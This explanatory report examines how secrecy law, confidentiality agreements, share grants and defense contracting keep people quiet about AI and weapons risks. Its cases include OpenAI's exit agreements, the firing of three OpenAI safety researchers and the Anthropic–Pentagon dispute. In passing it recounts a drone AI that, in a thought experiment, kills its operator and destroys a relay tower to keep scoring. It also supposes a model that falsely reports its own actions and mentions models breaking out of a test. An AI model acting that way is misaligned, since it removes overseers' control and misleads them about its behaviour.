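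A month later, the Department of War (2025) restricted contact with Congress. Its October 15 memo, effective immediately, required personnel acting in their official capacity to get approval before any interaction with members of Congress or elected state officials. Hegseth and his deputy warned that unauthorized contacts, "no matter how well-intentioned", could undermine the department's priorities. The memo exempted the inspector general and left whistleblowers' legal rights intact. It therefore doesn't cover an engineer who writes to a senator as a private citizen, though a nervous engineer might still choose not to write.

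The best-known proposal went further. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025), a Washington Post story, describes draft memos that would have covered more than 5,000 people in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff. All of them would have faced random polygraph tests and had to sign an agreement not to release any non-public information without approval or a defined process. The memos were unsigned and undated, and a Pentagon spokesman denied the story, according to The Independent. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025), which logs the department's measures against leaks, had listed nothing newer by August 2026. This suggests the plan did not take effect in that form, although the department could have adopted parts of it quietly.

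Both ideas were carried out in narrower forms. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the Pentagon had asked officials involved in operations in Latin America to sign nondisclosure agreements. Lamothe and Nakashima report in *Hegseth team told to stop polygraph tests after complaint to White House* that Hegseth's team had already given polygraphs to people around him that April, and stopped only after an adviser who feared being tested complained to the White House. In August 2026, officials told CBS News that some of the highest-ranking people in the military had taken polygraphs in an investigation of leaks about weapons stockpiles (*Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*). Both rounds of polygraphs were part of leak investigations, not random tests of thousands of people.

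In 2026, the federal government was also considering a nondisclosure agreement for staff across agencies who handle sensitive information, including operational plans. Its personnel agency, OPM, published a template and asked for public comment. Agencies could choose whether to use it. If they did, employees who refused to sign could lose their jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House plans to issue NDAs for federal workers to prevent leaks*. The draft preserved existing whistleblower protections.

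The government's stated reason for these measures has some merit, because leaks can endanger troops and an enemy could use the number of missiles left in a stockpile. But existing law already covered classified facts of that kind. A former senior defense official told the Post that the drafts duplicated duties people already had and that their overriding theme was to cause "as much fear in the workplace as possible". If so, the drafts could have caused that fear even if nobody signed them, because staff could read about them in the newspaper.

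### What happened to four people who spoke

In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They warned that the first country to use the bombs might open the door to "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

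Szilard obeyed the secrecy rules and sent the petition through official channels. It reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, who held it until August 1. Truman was abroad at a conference and probably never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6. Szilard then tried to publish the petition, but the Army insisted that it was secret, and the public could not read it until 1961. The bomb's existence was already public when he tried, so it is hard to see what the Army was protecting apart from its own reputation. Today's ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment would give a petitioner a better argument, but it would not have stopped Groves from delaying the petition.

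Secrecy also hid how common such doubts were. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July, only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46%, preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender.

David Parnas found a way to speak without revealing any secrets. In 1985 Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on military aircraft, joined a Pentagon panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. He resigned within weeks and published his reasons in eight short essays, concluding that nobody could ever trust the shield. He argued that programmers could not know in advance what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, and that nobody could test the complete system under realistic conditions without a nuclear war.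 Large programs become reliable only after people have used them, found the errors and fixed them, and an attack would be over before anyone could do that.

Parnas's argument required no classified information, because it depended on how people write large programs. Other experts could check it, and some disagreed. The rest of the panel reported later that year that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into loosely connected parts that could work independently. Parnas was mainly warning that the system would not perform as promised. The link to catastrophe was indirect. He expected the United States to keep its missiles because it could not trust the system, and the Soviet Union to build more in case the system worked. Unlike most defense engineers, he also had a university post to return to.

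Secrecy mattered far more in another dispute about the same initiative, involving Roy Woodruff, who headed the nuclear weapons program at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. The physicist Edward Teller, a founder of the laboratory, was promoting a laser powered by a nuclear explosion. In classified letters in 1983 and 1984, he told senior officials that work on the laser was far advanced and that a single device the size of a desk might be able to destroy the Soviet Union's entire land-based missile force. Woodruff thought these claims went well beyond the evidence and drafted letters to correct them, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, refused to let him send the letters.

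Woodruff's boss stopped him from writing to the officials. Secrecy law did not prevent it, since they had clearances and had already received Teller's version. Woodruff resigned from his position in October 1985, and the public learned about the dispute two years later, after he had filed a grievance over his treatment. Secrecy did make the problem worse, because independent physicists could not examine the test data and challenge Teller. Woodruff was objecting to overstated claims about the laser's performance, not warning that it would cause a disaster, although leaders who overestimated a missile shield could have made worse decisions about nuclear weapons.

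Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator could forbid an attack, and the drone lost points when that happened, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalized it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed the orders. The story spread around the world within days.

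The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, but he added that the outcome was plausible. Most AI researchers would agree, since a system that maximizes a score may well learn to remove whatever lowers it. He could have called it a thought experiment from the start without breaking any rule, and the press would probably have ignored it.

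There is no evidence that the simulation took place, and the denial is probably true. But newspaper readers could not check either the story or the correction. If the Air Force had run the simulation and classified the result, Hamilton could not have confirmed it. Officers who watched the episode could also see how quickly a remark about autonomy at a professional conference could embarrass their service internationally. Under the rules introduced in 2025, an officer planning a similar talk would probably need written approval to attend.

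## How do AI companies' contracts and share grants restrain their staff?

Contracts restrain most AI company staff, and the usual penalties for breaking them are dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of company shares. Most staff never see classified information, so they are unlikely to go to prison for describing a failed test.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company sees a new model give a false account of its own actions in 12 of 200 test runs, and the company releases the model anyway. The researcher could offer an opinion by saying that such models are hard to monitor, disclose a non-public fact by revealing the 12 runs, or criticize the employer by saying it released the model too soon. Different contract and share grant terms apply to each of these statements.

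### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

A new employee normally signs a confidentiality agreement before starting work. It tends to cover everything non-public about the company, and it still applies after the employee leaves. The researcher can therefore criticize the company and say that the release came too soon, but can't reveal the 12 runs behind that opinion, even though any listener would ask how the researcher knew.

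Companies have good reasons for these agreements, since a rival could use a training method and a criminal could use an unfixed security flaw. But the agreements also cover much information that neither could use. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, separates trade secrets, which could help another organization copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. The 12 runs probably belong with the internal discussions. A competitor couldn't build anything from them, but the researcher has still promised not to reveal them.

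Trade-secret law is a second restraint, and it covers the more valuable information. In US law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A company can sue someone who reveals one and ask a court to stop further disclosure. Stealing a trade secret is also a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, so a researcher who warned the public without being paid for it would be unlikely to be prosecuted.

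Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers court documents filed under seal. A researcher might know, for example, that an AI model failed a test before its release. If the company had told investors that the model passed every test, the researcher might suspect fraud and could safely give the details to an official in confidence. If the release was reckless but legal, the immunity would not apply. It would not cover a disclosure to a journalist or an independent safety group in either case.

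The immunity also covers only trade-secret claims. The act doesn't mention lawsuits for breach of contract, although a court may refuse to enforce a contract that would conceal a crime. Employers are supposed to describe the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue an employee under the act, but it can't recover its legal fees or the extra damages that courts can award for deliberate theft.

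### Promises not to criticize

A non-disparagement agreement restrains criticism directly. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes an agreement in which an OpenAI employee promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. An employee who broke the promise would be liable for all the damage OpenAI suffered.

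Defamation law already lets a company sue over false statements of fact. A promise not to make "disparaging" statements also covers true ones, so the researcher could not criticize the release even if the company had published the 12 runs itself. The researcher could still give general opinions about AI, but saying that "companies are releasing models nobody can monitor" would be risky for someone who had only ever worked at one of those companies.

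### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that they would never criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. According to company documents published by the news site Vox, people who did not sign within 60 days could lose all their vested equity. Employers often offer departing staff extra money for such a promise, and those who refuse are no worse off, but OpenAI's staff risked losing pay for work they had already done.

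Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI that April and refused to sign the agreement. He had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems approached human ability, and he wanted to be free to say so. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and he said it was about 85% of his family's wealth. Because he had not signed, he could also tell people that the agreement existed, which his former colleagues could not do.

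Vox reported the terms on May 17. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents that contained it and bore his signature. Within a week OpenAI had released former employees from their promise not to criticize it, unless the promise was mutual. It had also told them that it would not cancel their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

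OpenAI has said that it never canceled anyone's equity. That may well be true, but it is little evidence of how well the threat worked, because the company has no reason to cancel anything if everyone signs and keeps quiet.

OpenAI's agreements with staff may also have discouraged them from talking to the government. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that in July whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. They alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up any reward for reporting. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law. OpenAI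 replied that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

If the whistleblowers were right about the consent requirement, it was probably more harmful than the ban on criticism, because it would have kept facts from officials with the power to investigate. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had granted it. He might not have learned much from the answer, because employees who want to report their employer are unlikely to ask it for permission first.

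Changing the documents may not undo their effect either. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, thought the senators' requests to OpenAI were "not sufficient" to cure the chilling effect, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. People who signed the old terms may keep obeying them until someone clearly tells them they no longer have to.

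### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. All four still at OpenAI signed anonymously.

The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only "weak obligations" to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society, in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2024). They thought ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

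1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. It will create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism in which staff can raise concerns about risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
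4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first commitment would free the researcher to criticize the release, but only the fourth would allow them to publish the 12 runs. The fourth is also the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would have to judge when the other processes had failed, and one who judged badly could publish something that helped an attacker. The signers partly addressed this by accepting that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should try it first.

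The letter contained little new information. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. Confidentiality agreements may have kept the signers from saying more, or they may have had no damaging details to give.

### What changed at Anthropic

Anthropic's past agreements were milder than OpenAI's, by its own account. In mid-2024 one of its cofounders wrote that the company had never tied a non-disparagement agreement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the US. The cofounder said that these terms conflicted with the company's mission and that the company had been removing them since June 1.

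Anthropic also told everyone who had signed such an agreement that they were free to disclose it. It did not deny that some agreements had been confidential, so some former employees may have been unable to explain their silence before then. The cofounder added that the company would not enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic made a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments.

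The changes at both companies mostly concerned criticism, and neither company allowed staff to publish confidential test results. This fits what happened in 2026, when staff put their names to opinions and criticism but mostly gave facts anonymously. The contracts don't fully explain this, because support from executives also made criticism safer. But staff would probably have said much less under the old OpenAI terms.

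### What an employee stands to lose

Share grants make it more expensive to lose a job, though they don't forbid anyone to speak. Suppose the researcher received shares worth $1.6 million that vest evenly over four years, and speaks out after one year. By then $400,000 has vested and $1.2 million has not. An employee who resigns or is dismissed normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. The table shows how much the researcher would lose if the company responded by dismissing them, assuming the share price stays the same.

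| Years worked | Loss under ordinary vesting | Loss if the company also cancels vested shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.2 million | $1.6 million |
| 2 | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |
| 3 | $0.4 million | $1.6 million |
| 4 | Nothing | $1.6 million |

Under ordinary vesting, employees have fewer unvested shares to lose the longer they stay, and long-serving employees have often seen the most. But companies tend to grant more shares every year or so, and few employees ever reach the point where all their shares have vested. A company that can cancel vested shares has as much leverage over a long-serving employee as over a new hire, and it keeps that leverage after they leave.

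The researcher would lose less than $1.2 million, because that sum is pay for three more years of work, which the researcher could do for someone else. If another company offered shares worth $250,000 a year, the researcher would recover $750,000 and lose only $450,000. A researcher who put the chance of dismissal at 20% would expect to lose $90,000 on average by speaking.

The expected loss from speaking grows quickly when share prices rise. If the shares have tripled in price since the grant, the unvested part is worth $3.6 million. The new employer will still offer $250,000 a year, since companies usually set grants by their value on the day they are made. Dismissal would now cost the researcher $2.85 million, and the expected loss from speaking would be $570,000, more than six times the earlier figure. During a boom in AI shares, an ordinary contract can therefore discourage people from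 speaking more than its drafters intended.

Once employees have decided to leave, ordinary vesting gives them no reason to keep quiet afterwards, because they lose their unvested shares whether or not they speak. Jacob Coxon, for example, would have lost his Anthropic shares even if he had resigned quietly, because he left before they vested. Kokotajlo, by contrast, could have kept shares worth nearly $2 million by signing an agreement not to criticize his former employer.

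Vested shares in a private company can also be hard to sell because they have no public market. Staff often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares and decides who may sell and how many. A critic who kept $400,000 in shares but could not take part in a tender offer would have no easy way to turn them into cash. In June 2024, OpenAI said that former employees could take part in these sales on the same terms as current ones. The next month, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), senators asked the company to give up any other power it could use to penalize critics, such as blocking them from tender offers. OpenAI replied only that it had never canceled vested equity and would not do so.

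Money doesn't keep all staff quiet. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who supported Coxon in public, presumably own a lot of Anthropic shares. But their chief executive has the same fear they do, so they may have thought dismissal unlikely. An employee's expected loss from speaking depends as much on the chance of dismissal as on the size of the grant.

### After Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market in November 2026. Newly listed companies usually forbid staff to sell for up to six months. After that, employees can sell vested shares on the open market, so the company can no longer stop critics from selling by excluding them from a tender offer. The listing should make it easier for people with a lot of vested shares to resign and speak. It helps recent hires much less, because they would still lose their unvested shares if they resigned, and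 they can now check what those shares are worth every day.

The listing also creates a legal risk for anyone who sells shares before speaking out. Trading on important non-public information is illegal. If the researcher sold shares in the week before revealing the 12 test runs, prosecutors could argue that the researcher knew the news would push the price down. It is safer to keep the shares and accept the loss, which raises the financial cost of speaking.

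A warning now affects colleagues' wealth more visibly too. Suppose 3,000 employees each hold shares worth $5 million, and a warning lowers the price by 2%. The speaker loses $100,000, but the staff as a whole lose $300 million, and they could see the loss within minutes. Some people already keep quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and a fall in the share price would harm more of those colleagues.

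The listing could help facts come out in one respect. A listed company must regularly make formal statements to investors about its risks, and a seriously misleading one can be securities fraud. An employee who knows such a statement is false has a suspected violation of law to report, as the trade-secret immunity requires. If the company had said nothing about the danger, the same employee might have had nothing illegal to report.

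Anthropic's listing will probably make it easier for most of its staff to leave and criticize the company. It will probably also make current employees more careful with facts, because the company's lawyers now have to think about shareholders as well as competitors.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. On October 8 the three published a four-page letter disputing this. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. It added that it had never fired anyone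 for raising concerns, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which its models broke out of a test. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Balesni was also working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by people who monitor them. Wang managed programs for the safety team. Each described being given a different reason for the dismissal:

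| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

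Korbak said OpenAI gave him the reason only verbally. Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) add in their opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that Wang said she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. The article supports the researchers, and Koch and Scorah work with AI whistleblowers.

OpenAI's account is less specific. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) says that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers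 Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI and deny being the source of a September news article about how hard it is to monitor the company's Astra model. In their letter they say they do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond "the mandates of our jobs".

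Both sides could be describing the same conversations honestly. A person whose job is to talk to METR has to decide, perhaps many times a day, which details belong in an answer. Korbak may have thought a detail belonged, and a manager who read the exchange later may have disagreed. An employer has reason to worry about disappearing messages because it can't check them, but many people who work on security routinely delete their messages. If the messages really are gone, nobody can use them to show whether the researchers leaked anything.

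Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers was justified or a pretext. The public doesn't know what information OpenAI believes they mishandled, who received it or which policy this broke. It also doesn't know whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs, which would be some of the best evidence about OpenAI's motive. On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them, and requested an answer by November 13. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to say little, such as protecting the former employees' privacy, avoiding a lawsuit or not revealing the confidential information again.

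OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said that he had only shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing sensitive material. He also said that he had earlier annoyed executives with a memo to the board about weak security, but the company denied that it fired him over the memo. thezvi notes in *OpenAI #8* that the details of the dismissal come from Aschenbrenner himself. In January 2026 the company fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she flatly denies. These cases make it more plausible that the reason OpenAI gave in October was a pretext, but they don't prove it, since a large company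 will sometimes fire people who have raised concerns for unrelated reasons.

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals may have frightened other employees. The three wrote that the company's handling and explanation of the firings was making current staff "afraid to speak". Wang thought anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next. They may have heard this from friends at the company, but they are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. OpenAI praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

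Even if OpenAI is right and the three broke a clear rule that had nothing to do with safety, colleagues who don't know which rule it was can't be sure they are following it. Staff who work with outside evaluators have the most reason to worry, because Korbak and Balesni both say they lost their jobs over such contacts. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit what auditors can see. OpenAI said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. Even with a contract in place, a nervous employee might ask a lawyer before answering each of an assessor's questions, and leave out anything the assessor didn't ask about.

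## How does selling to the military affect what firms say about autonomy?

A company that criticizes the military can lose it as a customer. Companies that build autonomous weapons promote them at trade shows, in recruitment campaigns and before Congress, but they have more reason to keep quiet about where the technology fails and what it should not do. When Anthropic publicly insisted on limits on the technology's use in 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

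### What a contractor has to lose

Lockheed Martin, the largest US defense contractor, makes nearly three-quarters of its sales to the US government. Most of the rest go to other governments, usually with the US government's permission. A company that makes missile-warning systems can't replace an offended customer as easily as an ordinary software company can, because it has one main buyer, which also decides which foreign governments may buy the product.

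A company that builds a prototype for the military hopes to win the production contract and then decades of upgrades and repairs, so a quarrel over one test can put far more money at risk than the test cost. Officials also rate each contractor's performance, and buyers consult those ratings when they compare later bids. The ratings cover cost, schedule and quality, but officials may also consider how cooperative the company was. Even without any threat, a company may wonder how a newspaper interview about a failed trial would affect its next rating.

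People also move between the Pentagon and its contractors. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that in 2019, 14 large contractors employed more than 1,700 former senior and acquisition officials from the Pentagon. They bring useful knowledge of how weapons fail in service. But an officer who hopes to join a contractor, or an engineer who hopes to join the Pentagon, has a reason not to criticize either in public. Investors add to the pressure, especially at young companies whose value depends on contracts they have not yet won. If an executive says a drone isn't ready to choose its own targets, investors may expect the company to sell fewer of them.

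A contractor whose system fails has an incentive to settle the problem privately with the Pentagon. It has little reason to hide the failure from the Pentagon itself. The Pentagon usually receives the test results, and a contractor that falsifies them risks prosecution for fraud. Whether the public hears of the failure then depends largely on officials who may have their own reasons to protect the program.

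### Unclassified facts that still need approval

One standard contract clause gives those officials formal control over what a supplier may publish, even when nothing is classified. Under clause 252.204-7000 of the Pentagon's procurement rules, DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a contractor "shall not release to anyone outside the Contractor's organization any unclassified information" about the contract or "any program related to this contract". The exceptions are information that is already public, some research that involves no protected defense information, and anything the contracting officer approves in writing.

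Suppose the missile-warning trial described earlier was unclassified, and the contractor wants to tell an engineering conference that its software mistook a satellite launch for an attack. The company has to ask permission at least ten business days in advance, identify the information, and explain why it wants to release it. The clause sets no standard for the officer's decision, so the company can't easily tell, as with classification, whether a refusal is meant to prevent harm or embarrassment.

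The clause has a sensible purpose: officials are supposed to use it where a contractor will handle unclassified information too sensitive to publish. It doesn't restrict opinions, so the contractor's chief executive could say at the same conference that a person should approve every launch. The clause binds engineers indirectly, through their confidentiality agreements with the company, although the law protects some reports they make to officials.

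Frontier AI companies may not have this exact clause in their contracts, because the Pentagon's 2025 deals with them were "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside most procurement rules. The two sides can still include similar terms.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

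Anthropic's terms for military customers already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He said the limits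 came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, not from doubts about the Pentagon's expertise in military operations.

In the emails, a practitioner privately raised the risks of autonomy with someone who could act on the warning. The emails became part of the court record because Anthropic sued. Without the lawsuit, the public would probably have seen only the general version that Amodei published on February 26, 2026, in which he said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do" but gave no test results.

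The argument was public by then. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Amodei had published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons and surveillance. When the two men met on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, and none had ever raised such concerns.

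Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

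Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The government backed away in court from the ban on all commercial activity, which had no legal effect, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*. Contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

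A supplier can't protect itself just by keeping its military business small. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least twenty times that amount. Most of the revenue at risk came from other customers, many of which also sell to the government. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

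### Why the Pentagon objected

The government's main argument was that commanders who depend on a model for an operation can't stop halfway to argue with its maker about the terms of use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. If his account is accurate, a commander under missile attack might have to wait for Anthropic to respond.

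Michael also wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. He cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports connected the incident to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the government had misunderstood. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

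There is also a democratic argument against letting vendors restrict lawful military uses of AI, which is that Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and voters can remove a president but not a software company's management. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

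Anthropic answered the technical charge fairly well. A Claude model doesn't change once the military has installed it, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down from outside. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before they use it. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

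Other evidence raises doubts about how much officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered using a law meant for essential suppliers. On March 4, the day after the designation was signed, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, government agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and some had reportedly begun using it. The interest in Mythos does not by itself contradict the fear of sabotage, since a government can value a product and still worry about depending on its maker. It is harder to explain why an official would be close to signing a contract with a company he had just described as hostile.

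### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war. The final rulings came a month apart:

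| | California district court, August 27 | Washington appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
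| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The courts disagree partly because of how the laws are worded. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower definition, but it read the 2018 law to cover any supplier that could use its control of a product to deny the military some function, whatever the motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well. The lack of a remote "kill switch" did not reassure it, because the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each one in training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously the possibility that models with too many constraints could shut down and cause an operation to fail.

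Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deliberate subversion through deception, and that a supplier openly enforcing its contract was quite different. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the industry association CCIA similarly argued that the ruling leaves technology companies uncertain about working with the military.

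On free speech, the two courts disagreed about what caused the designation. Both accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. The appeals court majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for safety since its founding and that the Pentagon had still given it a contract. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay, and acted only when he rejected the contract term.

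Lin pointed out that Anthropic had kept the same two limits for about two years while the Pentagon praised its work. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. In his memo, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and found that the government had not shown this.

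The evidence suggests that both factors mattered. Anthropic had kept its military business through years of advocacy, so its opinions alone probably did not provoke the designation. But the memo's complaints about the press suggest that publicity made the punishment more likely or more severe. The government could have replaced a supplier whose terms it found unacceptable without the president denouncing the company or Hegseth threatening its unrelated business.

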